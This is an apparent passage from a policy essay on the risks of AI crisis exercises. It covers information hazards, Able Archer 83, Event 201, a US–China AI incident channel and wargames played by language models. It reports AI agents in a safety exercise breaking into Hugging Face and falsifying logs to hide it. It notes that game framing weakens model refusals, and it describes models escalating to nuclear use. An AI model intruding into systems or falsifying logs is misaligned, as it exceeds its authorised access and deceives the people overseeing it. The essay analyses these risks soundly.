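Some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose a group is considering $N$ methods of attack, of which $g$ would work, and studies them in random order. On average, the number it has to study before it has found one that works is

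$$\frac{N+1}{g+1}$$

If 4 of 200 possible methods work, a group testing them in random order will try about 40 on average to find one that works. If a published list narrows the field to 20 methods and includes all 4, the average falls to about 4. At a week per method, the list saves the group about 36 weeks.

The list saves no time if the group's own experts could have narrowed the options just as well. It could even waste the group's time if it contained none of the four methods. This is a real possibility with Mengesha and colleagues' library, because they chose scenarios mainly for variety, not for how easily someone could bring them about.

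Comparing public documents can also reveal something that none of them contains alone. In an interview for Gingrich 360's *What Happens When a Biological Threat Escapes the Lab?*, the journalist Annie Jacobsen says she read declassified Pentagon wargame scenarios and unclassified pandemic-planning scenarios while researching *Biological War: A Scenario*. She noticed that every one of them stopped when anarchy broke out, regardless of the pathogen. She concluded that officials knew what would happen next and weren't telling, so she set out to discover it.

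Jacobsen's reaction is a harmless version of what Bostrom expects from an enemy who detects a secret. (The planners may have stopped there only because they had no useful decisions left to rehearse.) She wants her book to press institutions to prepare, but an attacker could compare the same documents. Defenders already rely on combining information. RAND's biosecurity strategy, for example, calls for detection systems that can spot suspicious patterns in activities that look harmless individually.

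Mengesha and colleagues say that existing scenarios stay underused because nobody has combined them into a statement of what governments must be able to do. If combining them is worth the effort for governments, the result is probably worth something to an adversary too. The best reply is that an attacker needs less information. A government has to prepare for many crises, so it benefits from a broad survey, whereas an attacker needs only one weakness. A language model could also do much of the compiling for an attacker, which would make a ready-made list less valuable.

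Their claim about functions holds up fairly well. Learning that a government needs to be able to cut off an AI system already in use doesn't teach anyone how to misuse one. The ratings are more revealing than the list, however. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a "pre-positioning gap", which measures how far the need for capabilities exceeds what a competent government could improvise:

| Threat class | Pre-positioning gap |
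|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| AI and biology | 38% |
| AI and cyberattacks | 36% |

An attacker could use the table to rank which crises governments would handle worst, but the ranking would currently be unreliable because the figures are based on only 13 of the 65 capabilities and describe a generic government. These limits are part of what makes the table safe to publish. A complete set of ratings would be more useful to both governments and attackers.

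Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing the capacities of individual countries next. If an audit found that a particular government could not shut down computing facilities on its own territory, it would reveal a real weakness in a known place. Their defence of the present list would not justify publishing that finding in full, though that government would badly need to see it.

Some adversaries could infer some of the gaps on their own. An intelligence service can study laws, budgets and organisation charts, and anybody can read that biological safeguards are fragmented. But an adversary who could infer a gap may not have done so. Inference takes work and may be wrong, and a report based on the views of serving officials can give an attacker enough confidence to act on a guess. In the earlier calculation about whether to publish, the chance that a misuser already knows a weakness should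 therefore be lower for a gap that only insiders can confirm.

Mengesha and colleagues also report that no body in Britain has clear responsibility for working out which AI crisis capabilities the government needs across its departments. They found this gap in public documents, so an adversary could too. The government could close it by giving one body that responsibility, which would cost little and take far less time than most attackers would need to exploit the gap. A weakness in outbreak surveillance may be just as easy to infer, but fixing it would require building the system, not just putting someone in charge.

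## Exercises that a rival mistakes for preparation

An exercise can alarm a rival even if the rival never obtains the scenario or findings. The rival's intelligence officers may notice that a neighbouring country's ministers, generals and technical staff are working through a crisis, and then have to judge whether it is only practice.

### Why practice looks like the real thing

A realistic exercise uses the same people, procedures and communications as a real operation, since otherwise it would test very little. An observer may therefore see much the same activity in both cases until the attack begins or the exercise ends.

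In 1968 the Soviet Union used Warsaw Pact exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia, as the historian Simon Miles notes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). A government that has hidden an invasion this way has good reason to suspect others of trying it.

Secrecy makes an exercise harder for an observer to interpret because it hides the script and timetable, which would show the exercise's purpose. The presence of senior people is also worrying because they could order a real attack.

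Some invented numbers show how such signs add up. Suppose that in a tense year an observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is preparing to attack. The observer then sees three signs, each twice as likely if the rival is preparing as if it is only practising. If the signs are independent, each one doubles the odds:

$$\frac{5}{95} \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = \frac{8}{19}$$

This is a probability of about 30 per cent. Suppose the observer then learns that the rival's head of government is taking no part. If leaders stay away from 90 per cent of exercises but only 10 per cent of real preparations, the odds fall by a factor of nine, and the probability drops to about 4.5 per cent, slightly below where it began. The leader's absence lowers the odds this much only because it would be hard to fake. If a leader could direct an attack while appearing to be on holiday, the observer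 would learn very little from the absence.

### Able Archer 83

The best-known case is Able Archer 83, which NATO held from 7 to 11 November 1983 to practise the move from conventional to nuclear war. It was a command-post exercise, which rehearses decisions and communications between headquarters, and it ended a larger series called Autumn Forge.

In the scenario, proxy wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen lead to Soviet invasions of Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Soviet troops then enter West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO replies with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. When these fail to stop the advance, it launches an all-out attack.

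The exercise came at a bad time. Two months earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. During the exercise, Soviet air bases in East Germany and Poland became more active. Some missile sites raised their alert level and held launch drills. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the alert and decided that American forces should not raise their readiness in response.

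The claim that this nearly led to war comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He recalled telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November that suggested to him that the KGB feared the exercise was the start of a nuclear first strike. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reports that the CIA's leaders dismissed the Soviet "war scare" as propaganda for more than a year. But in 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had reopened the question after a complaint from Perroots, concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". History News Network's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified. Reagan was really scared* reports that the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, spent 12 years getting the board's report released and regards it as proof that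 the scare was real.

Miles disagrees, drawing on Eastern Bloc archives. A pre-emptive strike would have required the involvement of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, but its first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came to its attention. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting over the airliner in September, so it would presumably have met over signs of a nuclear attack too. RYaN, the KGB's project for detecting such an attack, was also far from ready, and its list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986.

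Accounts also differ on whether the Soviet Union went on alert. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* describes it as going on high nuclear alert. But Sergei Akhromeev, then second in command of the Soviet General Staff, said there was no general alert. Officers at the missile sites were told to expect a higher risk of attack because of the 7 November holiday, which marked the Bolshevik Revolution.

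Miles has the better evidence about the Soviet leadership. The four publications of Gordievsky's account all depend on his memory, and the American board admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge". Perroots's memo, which surfaced after Miles's article, is also a Western document. It can show what American officers saw Soviet forces do, but it is much weaker evidence of what the Politburo feared. Miles repeated his view soon afterwards in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021).

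Some doubt remains, because historians have never had general access to the KGB's archives and much of the testimony comes from officials speaking years later. The Soviet leaders probably never came close to ordering a strike. But some of their forces reacted, and an American commander could have made matters worse by putting US forces on alert in response.

The Soviet side read the exercise correctly partly because NATO held a similar one every year. The National Security Council, which advises the US president on security, also kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it to signal that it was only a rehearsal. But much of the reassurance came from information that NATO was trying to keep secret. East German officers knew the script beforehand, a spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war, and Soviet listeners monitored NATO's nuclear communications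 and believed they would recognise a real launch order.

### Rehearsals without troops

An AI crisis exercise usually puts a dozen or so people in a room for a few hours. No aircraft take off and no missile site changes its alert level, so a rival has little reason to respond within minutes. It may not even know that the exercise happened. Able Archer is a poor guide in these respects, and the danger of a sudden war is much smaller.

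But Able Archer was mainly about decisions and messages, and so is an AI tabletop exercise. A rival that learns of one may see serving officials discussing how to respond if China reaches AGI first. If its spies obtain the papers, they may find invented intelligence reports and a list of options attributed to the president's staff, which in some games include sabotage or the use of force. A page separated from the rest could easily pass for a real policy paper.

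The harm would probably come slowly. A Chinese official who believed that Washington was planning to sabotage China's data centres might hide them, speed up the country's AI programme or prepare to retaliate. Each of these would look threatening to Washington. There is no public evidence that an AI exercise has had this effect. Chinese analysts can also read RAND's published reports to see how the games work. An exercise that its organisers repeat and describe openly should be easier to interpret than a secret one held once in a crisis, just as NATO's annual routine helped in 1983.

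AI systems in an exercise may also act outside it, a problem that command-post exercises rarely have. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. The exercise tested AI agents and had no officials playing roles, but the people whose systems were attacked could not tell from outside that it was a test.

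If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an American explanation that the attack was a test gone wrong. The explanation would have been true, but a government that had attacked on purpose could have said the same thing. In Able Archer the observer had to recognise a rehearsal before any harm was done, whereas here the harm would already have happened and only the intention would be in doubt.

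### Event 201 and the public

Members of the public can also misread an exercise. On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation held Event 201, a tabletop exercise in New York about a new coronavirus. In the scenario, the virus spreads from pigs to people in Brazil and kills 65 million people in 18 months. Covid-19 appeared in China within about two months, and people soon cited the exercise as proof that its sponsors had planned the pandemic.

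In January 2020 the Johns Hopkins centre said that the exercise had not been a prediction and that the centre did not expect the new outbreak to kill 65 million people, but this did little to end the rumours.

The organisers had hidden almost nothing. They streamed the exercise live, and the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention was one of the players. This openness let honest observers check what had happened, but it also gave conspiracy theorists video to quote from. Public health planners had worried about coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, so the resemblance was much less surprising than it looked.

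Organisers of AI exercises should expect similar accusations. If AI agents carried out an attack like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency, anyone who wanted to blame the United States could easily cite the published scenario as evidence. A hostile government might spread the accusation without believing it, and explaining the exercise in advance would not prevent that. Explanation is more useful with officials who are unsure whether the accusation is true, because they have a reason to find out.

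### Notice and observers

European states and their North American allies have an agreed way to make military exercises less alarming. Under the Vienna Document, which the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) first adopted in 1990, a state must give the others at least 42 days' notice of a large military activity. If the activity is larger still, it must invite them to send observers. The 2011 version sets these main thresholds for land forces:

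| Forces taking part | Notice required from | Observers required from |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |

An activity meets the threshold in a column if it reaches any one of the figures listed there. Lower troop thresholds apply to landings from the sea and parachute drops. The notice must state the activity's purpose, dates, area and forces involved, so that other states can compare it with what they see.

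The rules have gaps. A state need not give 42 days' notice of a snap exercise, one its own troops don't know about beforehand, and need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. States can also stay just under a threshold. For their Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that would have required observers, and several Western governments thought the true figure was far higher.

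The Vienna Document faced its hardest test in February 2022, when Russia had massed troops around Ukraine and was holding a joint exercise in Belarus. Ukraine used the agreement to demand an explanation of the build-up, but Russia did not provide one. Days later, Russian troops invaded, some of them from Belarus. The agreement could not stop a government that had decided on war, but Russia's refusal to explain was still informative, because a state with nothing to hide could easily have answered.

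These thresholds are based on numbers of soldiers and heavy weapons, so they would not apply to an AI tabletop exercise and probably would not have applied to Able Archer by itself. China is also outside the agreement. A version for AI would need other criteria, perhaps the seniority of the officials taking part or any use of live networks. It would also be harder to verify, because a meeting of 16 people has no equivalent of the tanks that observers can count from a hillside or a satellite.

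Advance notice could still help in a few cases. For example, a government planning to practise shutting down its data centres might tell its rivals the date, so that they don't mistake the sudden outage for the start of a cyberwar. The notice would have to be vague about which sites were involved, because an attacker would like to know when a particular site will be offline.

### Playing with the rival

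Organisers could invite a rival to take part in an exercise instead of explaining it to them. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held to find ways for rival states to reduce mistrust and the risk of miscalculation over AI. The measures it lists include tabletop exercises, crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents.

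Such measures are attractive because they can begin small. They are often voluntary, which suits governments reluctant to stake their reputation on a treaty, and they can develop into formal rules later. AI companies can carry out some of them without waiting for governments. Shoker and colleagues concede that some measures are less feasible than others in today's international climate. None of the institutions named on the proceedings is Chinese, so the proposal is better evidence of what one side would offer than of what both would accept.

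A joint exercise would fix a weakness in the Day After AGI series, in which nobody plays China. American participants in Robot Insurgency wanted China's help against a rogue AI, but they had to guess whether China would give it and what it would ask for in return. Chinese players could answer those questions, even if only as private individuals. They could also point out which American precautions would look like preparations for an attack, something an all-American group might never notice.

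American and Chinese experts have held unofficial talks on AI for years, but no public account seems to describe the two sides playing through an AI crisis together since the 2023 proposal. Such an exercise could have happened in private, as participants in such talks often value confidentiality.

A joint exercise would be useful. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in November 2026 that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. The United States and China could each write such scenarios alone, but the errors that matter most are likely to involve each side misjudging the other.

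### The American–Chinese incident channel

The US and Chinese governments have begun more official contact on AI. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two had held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese state media report *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

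China confirmed both in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements together. The obvious difference is that Washington uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, while Beijing uses "AI". The disagreement is minor, but an incident channel will need more precise terms than either.

The announcement left most of the practical questions open. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country. Before they could use the channel, both governments would need to require AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. The channel would probably also need its own technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the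 Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

Progress by late November was modest. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech before Trump's next trip to China that the two countries "are establishing" the channel, which suggests that it was not yet operating. He also expected them to exchange ideas on testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

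The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA pointed out that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar added in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

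A channel of this kind would address the Hugging Face problem directly, because a government whose company had lost control of its agents could warn the other before the victims worked out who was responsible. It would help less with the slower-building suspicion that an exercise is really a plan, unless the two governments also agreed to use it to announce exercises. None of the public statements mentions such an agreement, or any plan to practice using the channel before an emergency.

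### Leaks and deception

The main objection to playing with a rival is that each side would reveal too much. American players who work honestly through a simulated cyberattack would show how long they take to identify an attacker, which systems they protect first and what would make them retaliate. Shoker and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that research on making AI safe is separate enough from research on making it more capable that rivals can share the first and hold back the second. This is persuasive for methods of testing models but less so for crisis response, where knowing how well a country can defend itself also helps an attacker.

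Organisers can reduce the exposure by choosing a scenario that neither government would be ashamed to lose. If an AI agent of unknown origin attacked hospitals in a third country, for instance, the players could practise warning each other and comparing evidence without discussing their own defences. Retired officials and academics could take the roles, since they know how governments work but not necessarily the current plans. These choices make the exercise less realistic, and the more the players leave out, the less either government will learn about how the other would behave.

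Deception is a harder problem. A government could send friendly players to a joint exercise while preparing an attack, much as the Soviet Union used exercises with its allies before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. A government could also carry out a cyberattack and then use the incident channel to call it an accident. That excuse would be quite plausible if AI agents were involved, and the victim would lose time deciding whether to believe it.

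But a government can make this excuse without a channel, by telephone or through its embassy. The channel could make lying harder if the two sides agreed in advance what a warning must contain, such as the time the incident began, the systems affected and technical traces that the other side's experts can check. The victim could then check the report against its own logs. A government also couldn't use the excuse often, because few people would believe it after several accidents had all benefited the same country.

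The objection is therefore strongest against exercises meant to show that a rival's intentions are good, since players can pretend. It is much weaker against exercises that practise a procedure. Two governments that deeply distrust each other can still send a test message, measure how long it takes to reach someone with authority, and check whether both sides understood it the same way.

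## Exercises played by language models

Organisers who can't get a rival's officials to take part can have a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write more of it, play the rival instead. Models can also play every other role, including the moderator's. A game without people costs very little to repeat, so someone can run it thousands of times to search for an attack as well as to think about one.

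### How Snow Globe plays a game

Snow Globe is an open-source program from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe its design. A game runs in a loop:

1. Each player receives a role prompt, or persona, which says in a few sentences who it is and what it wants.
2. The program adds a situation report, made up of the scenario and a written history of the game so far. Players can get different histories, so that one side doesn't know everything the other does.
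3. The program asks what action the player takes in response, and the model writes its move in ordinary prose. In a team, each member writes an answer and a leader merges them.
4. A model acting as moderator adjudicates. It receives all the moves, with an instruction to weave them into a story of what happens over the next month, say.
5. The story goes into the history, and the next round begins.

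After the last round, the user can start again from the same scenario. The models' output is partly random, so no two runs are identical.

Snow Globe's weak point is adjudication. Its moderator is a language model that generates plausible outcomes without a map of the power grid or a table of missile ranges. Hogan and Brennen found that it sometimes repeated itself or made up plans that the players had never proposed. They think open-ended games depend on this tendency to invent, since nobody has written the outcomes in advance. However, a plan's success in Snow Globe therefore shows only that a model could write a believable story in which it succeeds.

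Hogan and Brennen used Snow Globe to run a tabletop exercise about an AI incident, in which a company's chess robot had broken a child's finger. The run took less than a minute on a consumer graphics card, while a small group of people would need at least 20 minutes. The players are also easy to change, because a Snow Globe persona can be a single sentence. When RAND was building an automated wargame, its researchers expected to spend most of 1984 writing fewer than six models of how a country escalates.

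Hogan and Brennen also tested whether personas affect the outcome. Two fictional nuclear powers disputed a province, and each leader was either a "dove", whose goal was to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk", who had a national goal to pursue even if it required starting a war. In 20 runs of each pairing, armed conflict broke out once between two doves, 4 times between a dove and a hawk, and 14 times between two hawks. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, but the difference between 1 and 14 almost certainly isn't. Hogan and Brennen warn against relying on the exact rates.

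In April 2025, In-Q-Tel and the CIA tried the Snow Globe system with six human players, who worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis with help from AI assistants. The players chose their assistants from six personas, including a Pacifist and an Aggressor (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, 2025). When a player asked the Aggressor for military options, it produced a detailed list.

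Three-quarters of survey respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Presumably only four of the six answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. All of them said the assistant "seemed accurate", which suggests they were inclined to trust it. That is a little worrying because the countries in the game were invented.

### From exploring to searching

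Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article by a wargaming practitioner, says that games with human players are usually run once or twice, while a team using AI can run a scenario thousands of times under different starting conditions. One or two runs are enough to explore a problem, but a team with thousands can search for the best answer, which for an attacker is the most effective attack.

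Suppose that a particular effective attack turns up in a fraction $q$ of runs. The chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent runs is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each run has a 1 in 200 chance of producing the attack, two runs have about a 1 per cent chance of producing it at least once, and 1,000 runs have a more than 99 per cent chance.

The searcher still has to recognise a plan that would work. As an invented example, suppose the 1,000 runs each produce a different plan, 5 of the plans would work, and the moderator correctly judges 90% of the good plans and 90% of the bad ones. It will approve about $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ good plans and $0.1 \times 995 = 99.5$ bad ones, so only about one approved plan in 23 would work. Repeating the search with the same model may not help, because the model may make the same mistakes every time. League and Dawson compare such repetition to weighing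 a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

For anyone who can test the plans, a list of 104 with 4 or 5 good ones is still much better than a list of 1,000. A state with its own specialists and practice networks could discard the failures, while an amateur gang would probably have to guess which plans work. Automated search should therefore help sponsors and capable states most. It could also mislead a sponsor that skips the testing, since most of the plans the search selects would fail.

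An automated exercise can produce a working game as well as a report. Anyone who has the game can change a role prompt and ask new questions, much as the drug researchers repurposed their toxicity models. Withholding the report may therefore protect very little if organisers share the game.

The Snow Globe software adds little risk by itself, because it is already public and an attacker could simply ask a language model for ideas. The danger comes mainly from the information organisers put into it. Brennan and colleagues plan to add declassified data and synthetic intelligence reports, which should be safe enough. But if a government added a real assessment of its water companies' weaknesses, someone could use the game to search that assessment for the best target.

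Presenting a decision as part of a game may also make models less likely to refuse. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models tested refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine engaged when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Exercises need this willingness, since a model that refuses to play the enemy is useless as a player, but it also means that a model's refusals give less protection inside an exercise than outside it.

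Some companies already sell AI for comparing military plans. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement aimed at military planning staffs, Scale AI promises to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36 per cent. It cites results from Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Because the figure comes from the vendor, it is weak evidence that planning got faster. Brennan and colleagues, writing in the CIA's journal, say more modestly that open-ended games can serve training, planning and decision support. The journal states that this is their view, not official policy.

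Combining games with planning would make it faster to turn an option into a plan. If an exercise ran on the planners' own software, they could already have a strike option in front of them, perhaps with forces and targets attached. Neither Scale AI nor Brennan and colleagues describe this happening with an option from an AI crisis exercise.

### Payne's nuclear crises

If models favour force, the options an automated exercise produces will tend to be strikes. The most alarming evidence that they do comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns.

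In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and announced an intention. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, without seeing the other side's choice for that turn. The action didn't have to match the announced intention.

Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of the games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, twice because a built-in "accident" escalated a model's less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

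GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, but the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

The 95 per cent figure covers every action at or above "limited nuclear use" on Payne's ladder. Two of the higher rungs are threats to attack cities, so a game could count without any weapon going off. Accidents also pushed actions up the ladder in 86 per cent of games. Some of the recorded nuclear use may therefore have been threatened or accidental.

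The rules also reward escalation. Each action has a hidden value on the ladder, and the side with the higher value gains territory in proportion to the difference. If the two sides choose actions with values $a$ and $b$, the first side's gain is roughly

$$\Delta \propto a-b$$

An action with a higher value $a$ gains more territory that turn, whatever the opponent does. There are exceptions, since threats to attack cities count for less until somebody has used a nuclear weapon, and heavy fighting destroys both sides' forces. But a side wins outright once its lead in territory is large enough, and any concession risks losing territory. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not their values, but they could learn from the results of earlier turns.

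Some of the scenarios also encourage escalation. In one, the players read that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that success requires decisive nuclear action. A model that launches a strike after reading this may simply be following its briefing.

Payne replies that the same rules and briefings produced very different behaviour. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini quickly escalated to strategic nuclear threats. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The rules therefore don't fully determine how the models behave, but comparing models under one set of rules can't show how much any of them would escalate under another.

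### Changing the rules

League and Dawson tried other rules on a very small scale. Their AI players, Red and Blue, played nuclear-armed neighbours with a long-running border dispute. The players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and at first they had no assigned goals. In the first version, they held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided escalation, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

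League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from a game's goals rather than from the models. They admit that three versions with a few runs each can't prove this. Their first two versions differed from Payne's games in both the goals and the form of the moves, so they can't say which difference mattered. The third version's result suggests that the goals did, assuming nothing else changed.

Snow Globe offers some support. Its players also wrote free-form moves, and they fought far more often when both had personas that put a national goal above peace. But this result concerns armed conflict in general, and a persona willing to accept war to reach its goal goes further than Red's instruction.

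A third design offers a menu of options but has no game. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models standalone questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state to choose one of five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use.

| Experiment | Moves | Goal | Length | Nuclear outcome |
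|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Menu of 30 | Gain territory, sometimes by a deadline | Up to 40 turns | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson, versions 1 and 2 | Free-form | Players set their own | Several turns | Demonstrations in version 1, no nuclear attacks |
| League and Dawson, version 3 | Free-form | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Several turns | Nuclear use |
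| Jensen and colleagues | Menu of 5 | None beyond the scenario | One question | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers, threats in 8–22% |

The gap between 2 and 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because one is a share of answers and the other a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing in each, which makes about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one would be

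$$1-0.98^{31} \approx 0.47$$

A chance of only about 9 per cent per choice would be enough to reach 95 per cent. Real choices aren't independent, since one strike makes another more likely, but a choice that is rare at any one point can still be a common outcome over a long game.

Menus alone therefore don't seem to make models use nuclear weapons. A goal, an opponent who hits back and many turns seem to matter more. Wording had a smaller effect in the benchmark. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possibility. This increased the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by at most 8 percentage points.

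Another explanation, which League and Dawson attribute to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, is that models learn from writing that covers coercion and nuclear strategy much more than it covers backing down. This explanation and the one based on goals could both be true, if models learn aggressive moves from the texts and their goals prompt them to use those moves. League and Dawson propose running one fixed version of a model a few hundred times, varying the form of the moves and the source of the goals separately. The experiment would be inexpensive, and somebody should run it before a government relies on automated games for advice about escalation.

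A single run would mean little, because a model's answers can change between runs. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Models' advice also varied by country. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some such differences may reflect countries' real nuclear policies. But an American exercise in which a model plays North Korea may make an attack look likely partly because of the country's name, and officials who think an attack is likely have more reason to consider striking first.

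The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, only one of two countries has nuclear weapons, and the model decides the tenth round after nine rounds of escalation. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

### Models beside human experts

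Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compare the models with people in the same position, so their studies can't show whether models are more aggressive than the officials they might advise. An older experiment, *Human vs. Machine*, made that comparison using a simulated crisis near Taiwan in which an American AI weapon misfires and kills members of China's maritime militia. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also simulated teams, with 80 games for each set-up.

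Teams could choose from 21 actions over two moves. The study found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose 16 of them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, but with only 48 human teams, the study could have missed fairly large differences. The differences it found had no simple pattern. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the humans to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets.

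The simulated teams were poor substitutes for people in other ways. Their discussions showed a "farcical harmony", and the players' backgrounds made no significant difference, even when the prompt described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Hogan and Brennen present their doves and hawks as evidence that personas can work. The results may be compatible, because Hogan and Brennen's personas set explicit goals about war, while a word like "pacifist" only describes a character.

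These three models are long out of date, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, but the method is still worth copying. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) also compares human and model choices, in a simulation involving the United States, China and Taiwan. The concern behind such comparisons long predates language models. When the US military first tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but also involved more nuclear use.

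### Red Kraken and Congress

On 21 July 2026, CSIS held Red Kraken, an exercise in which an adaptive AI agent plays China. The American players were members of two US House committees. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, China has effectively quarantined Taiwan in the summer of 2027 and wants to delay an American deployment.

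Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as the software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

In the first move, the Americans spread their tokens widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. In the second, the Americans protected the main transport hubs. The agent attacked the ports again and also attacked the commercial services that connect shippers with their customers. In the third, it switched to attacking undefended planning software. It had learned something from each defensive choice about what the Americans valued and what they had left exposed.

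The rules made this result likely. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the attacker knows where the defender's are. However the defender divides them, the five least-defended targets hold at most half, or 15 tokens. The attacker can match those with 15 of its own and spend the other 15 on a margin of three at each, so it always wins at least five of the ten targets:

$$15 + 5 \times 3 = 30$$

A program could do this without AI by sorting the targets by their defences. Red Kraken's agent also had to predict the American moves and judge which targets would cause the most delay. But its success shows little about how well it could find weaknesses in a real network, where it would not have ten labelled targets to choose from.

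CSIS wants the government to use such games much more widely. It asks Congress to fund them at the intelligence agencies, the Department of War, the national cybersecurity agency and the transport agencies. It also wants Congress to test bills against an AI attacker while drafting them, and the executive branch to do the same with new powers while putting them into effect. CSIS argues that defenders can stay ahead only by finding weaknesses faster than their rivals do.

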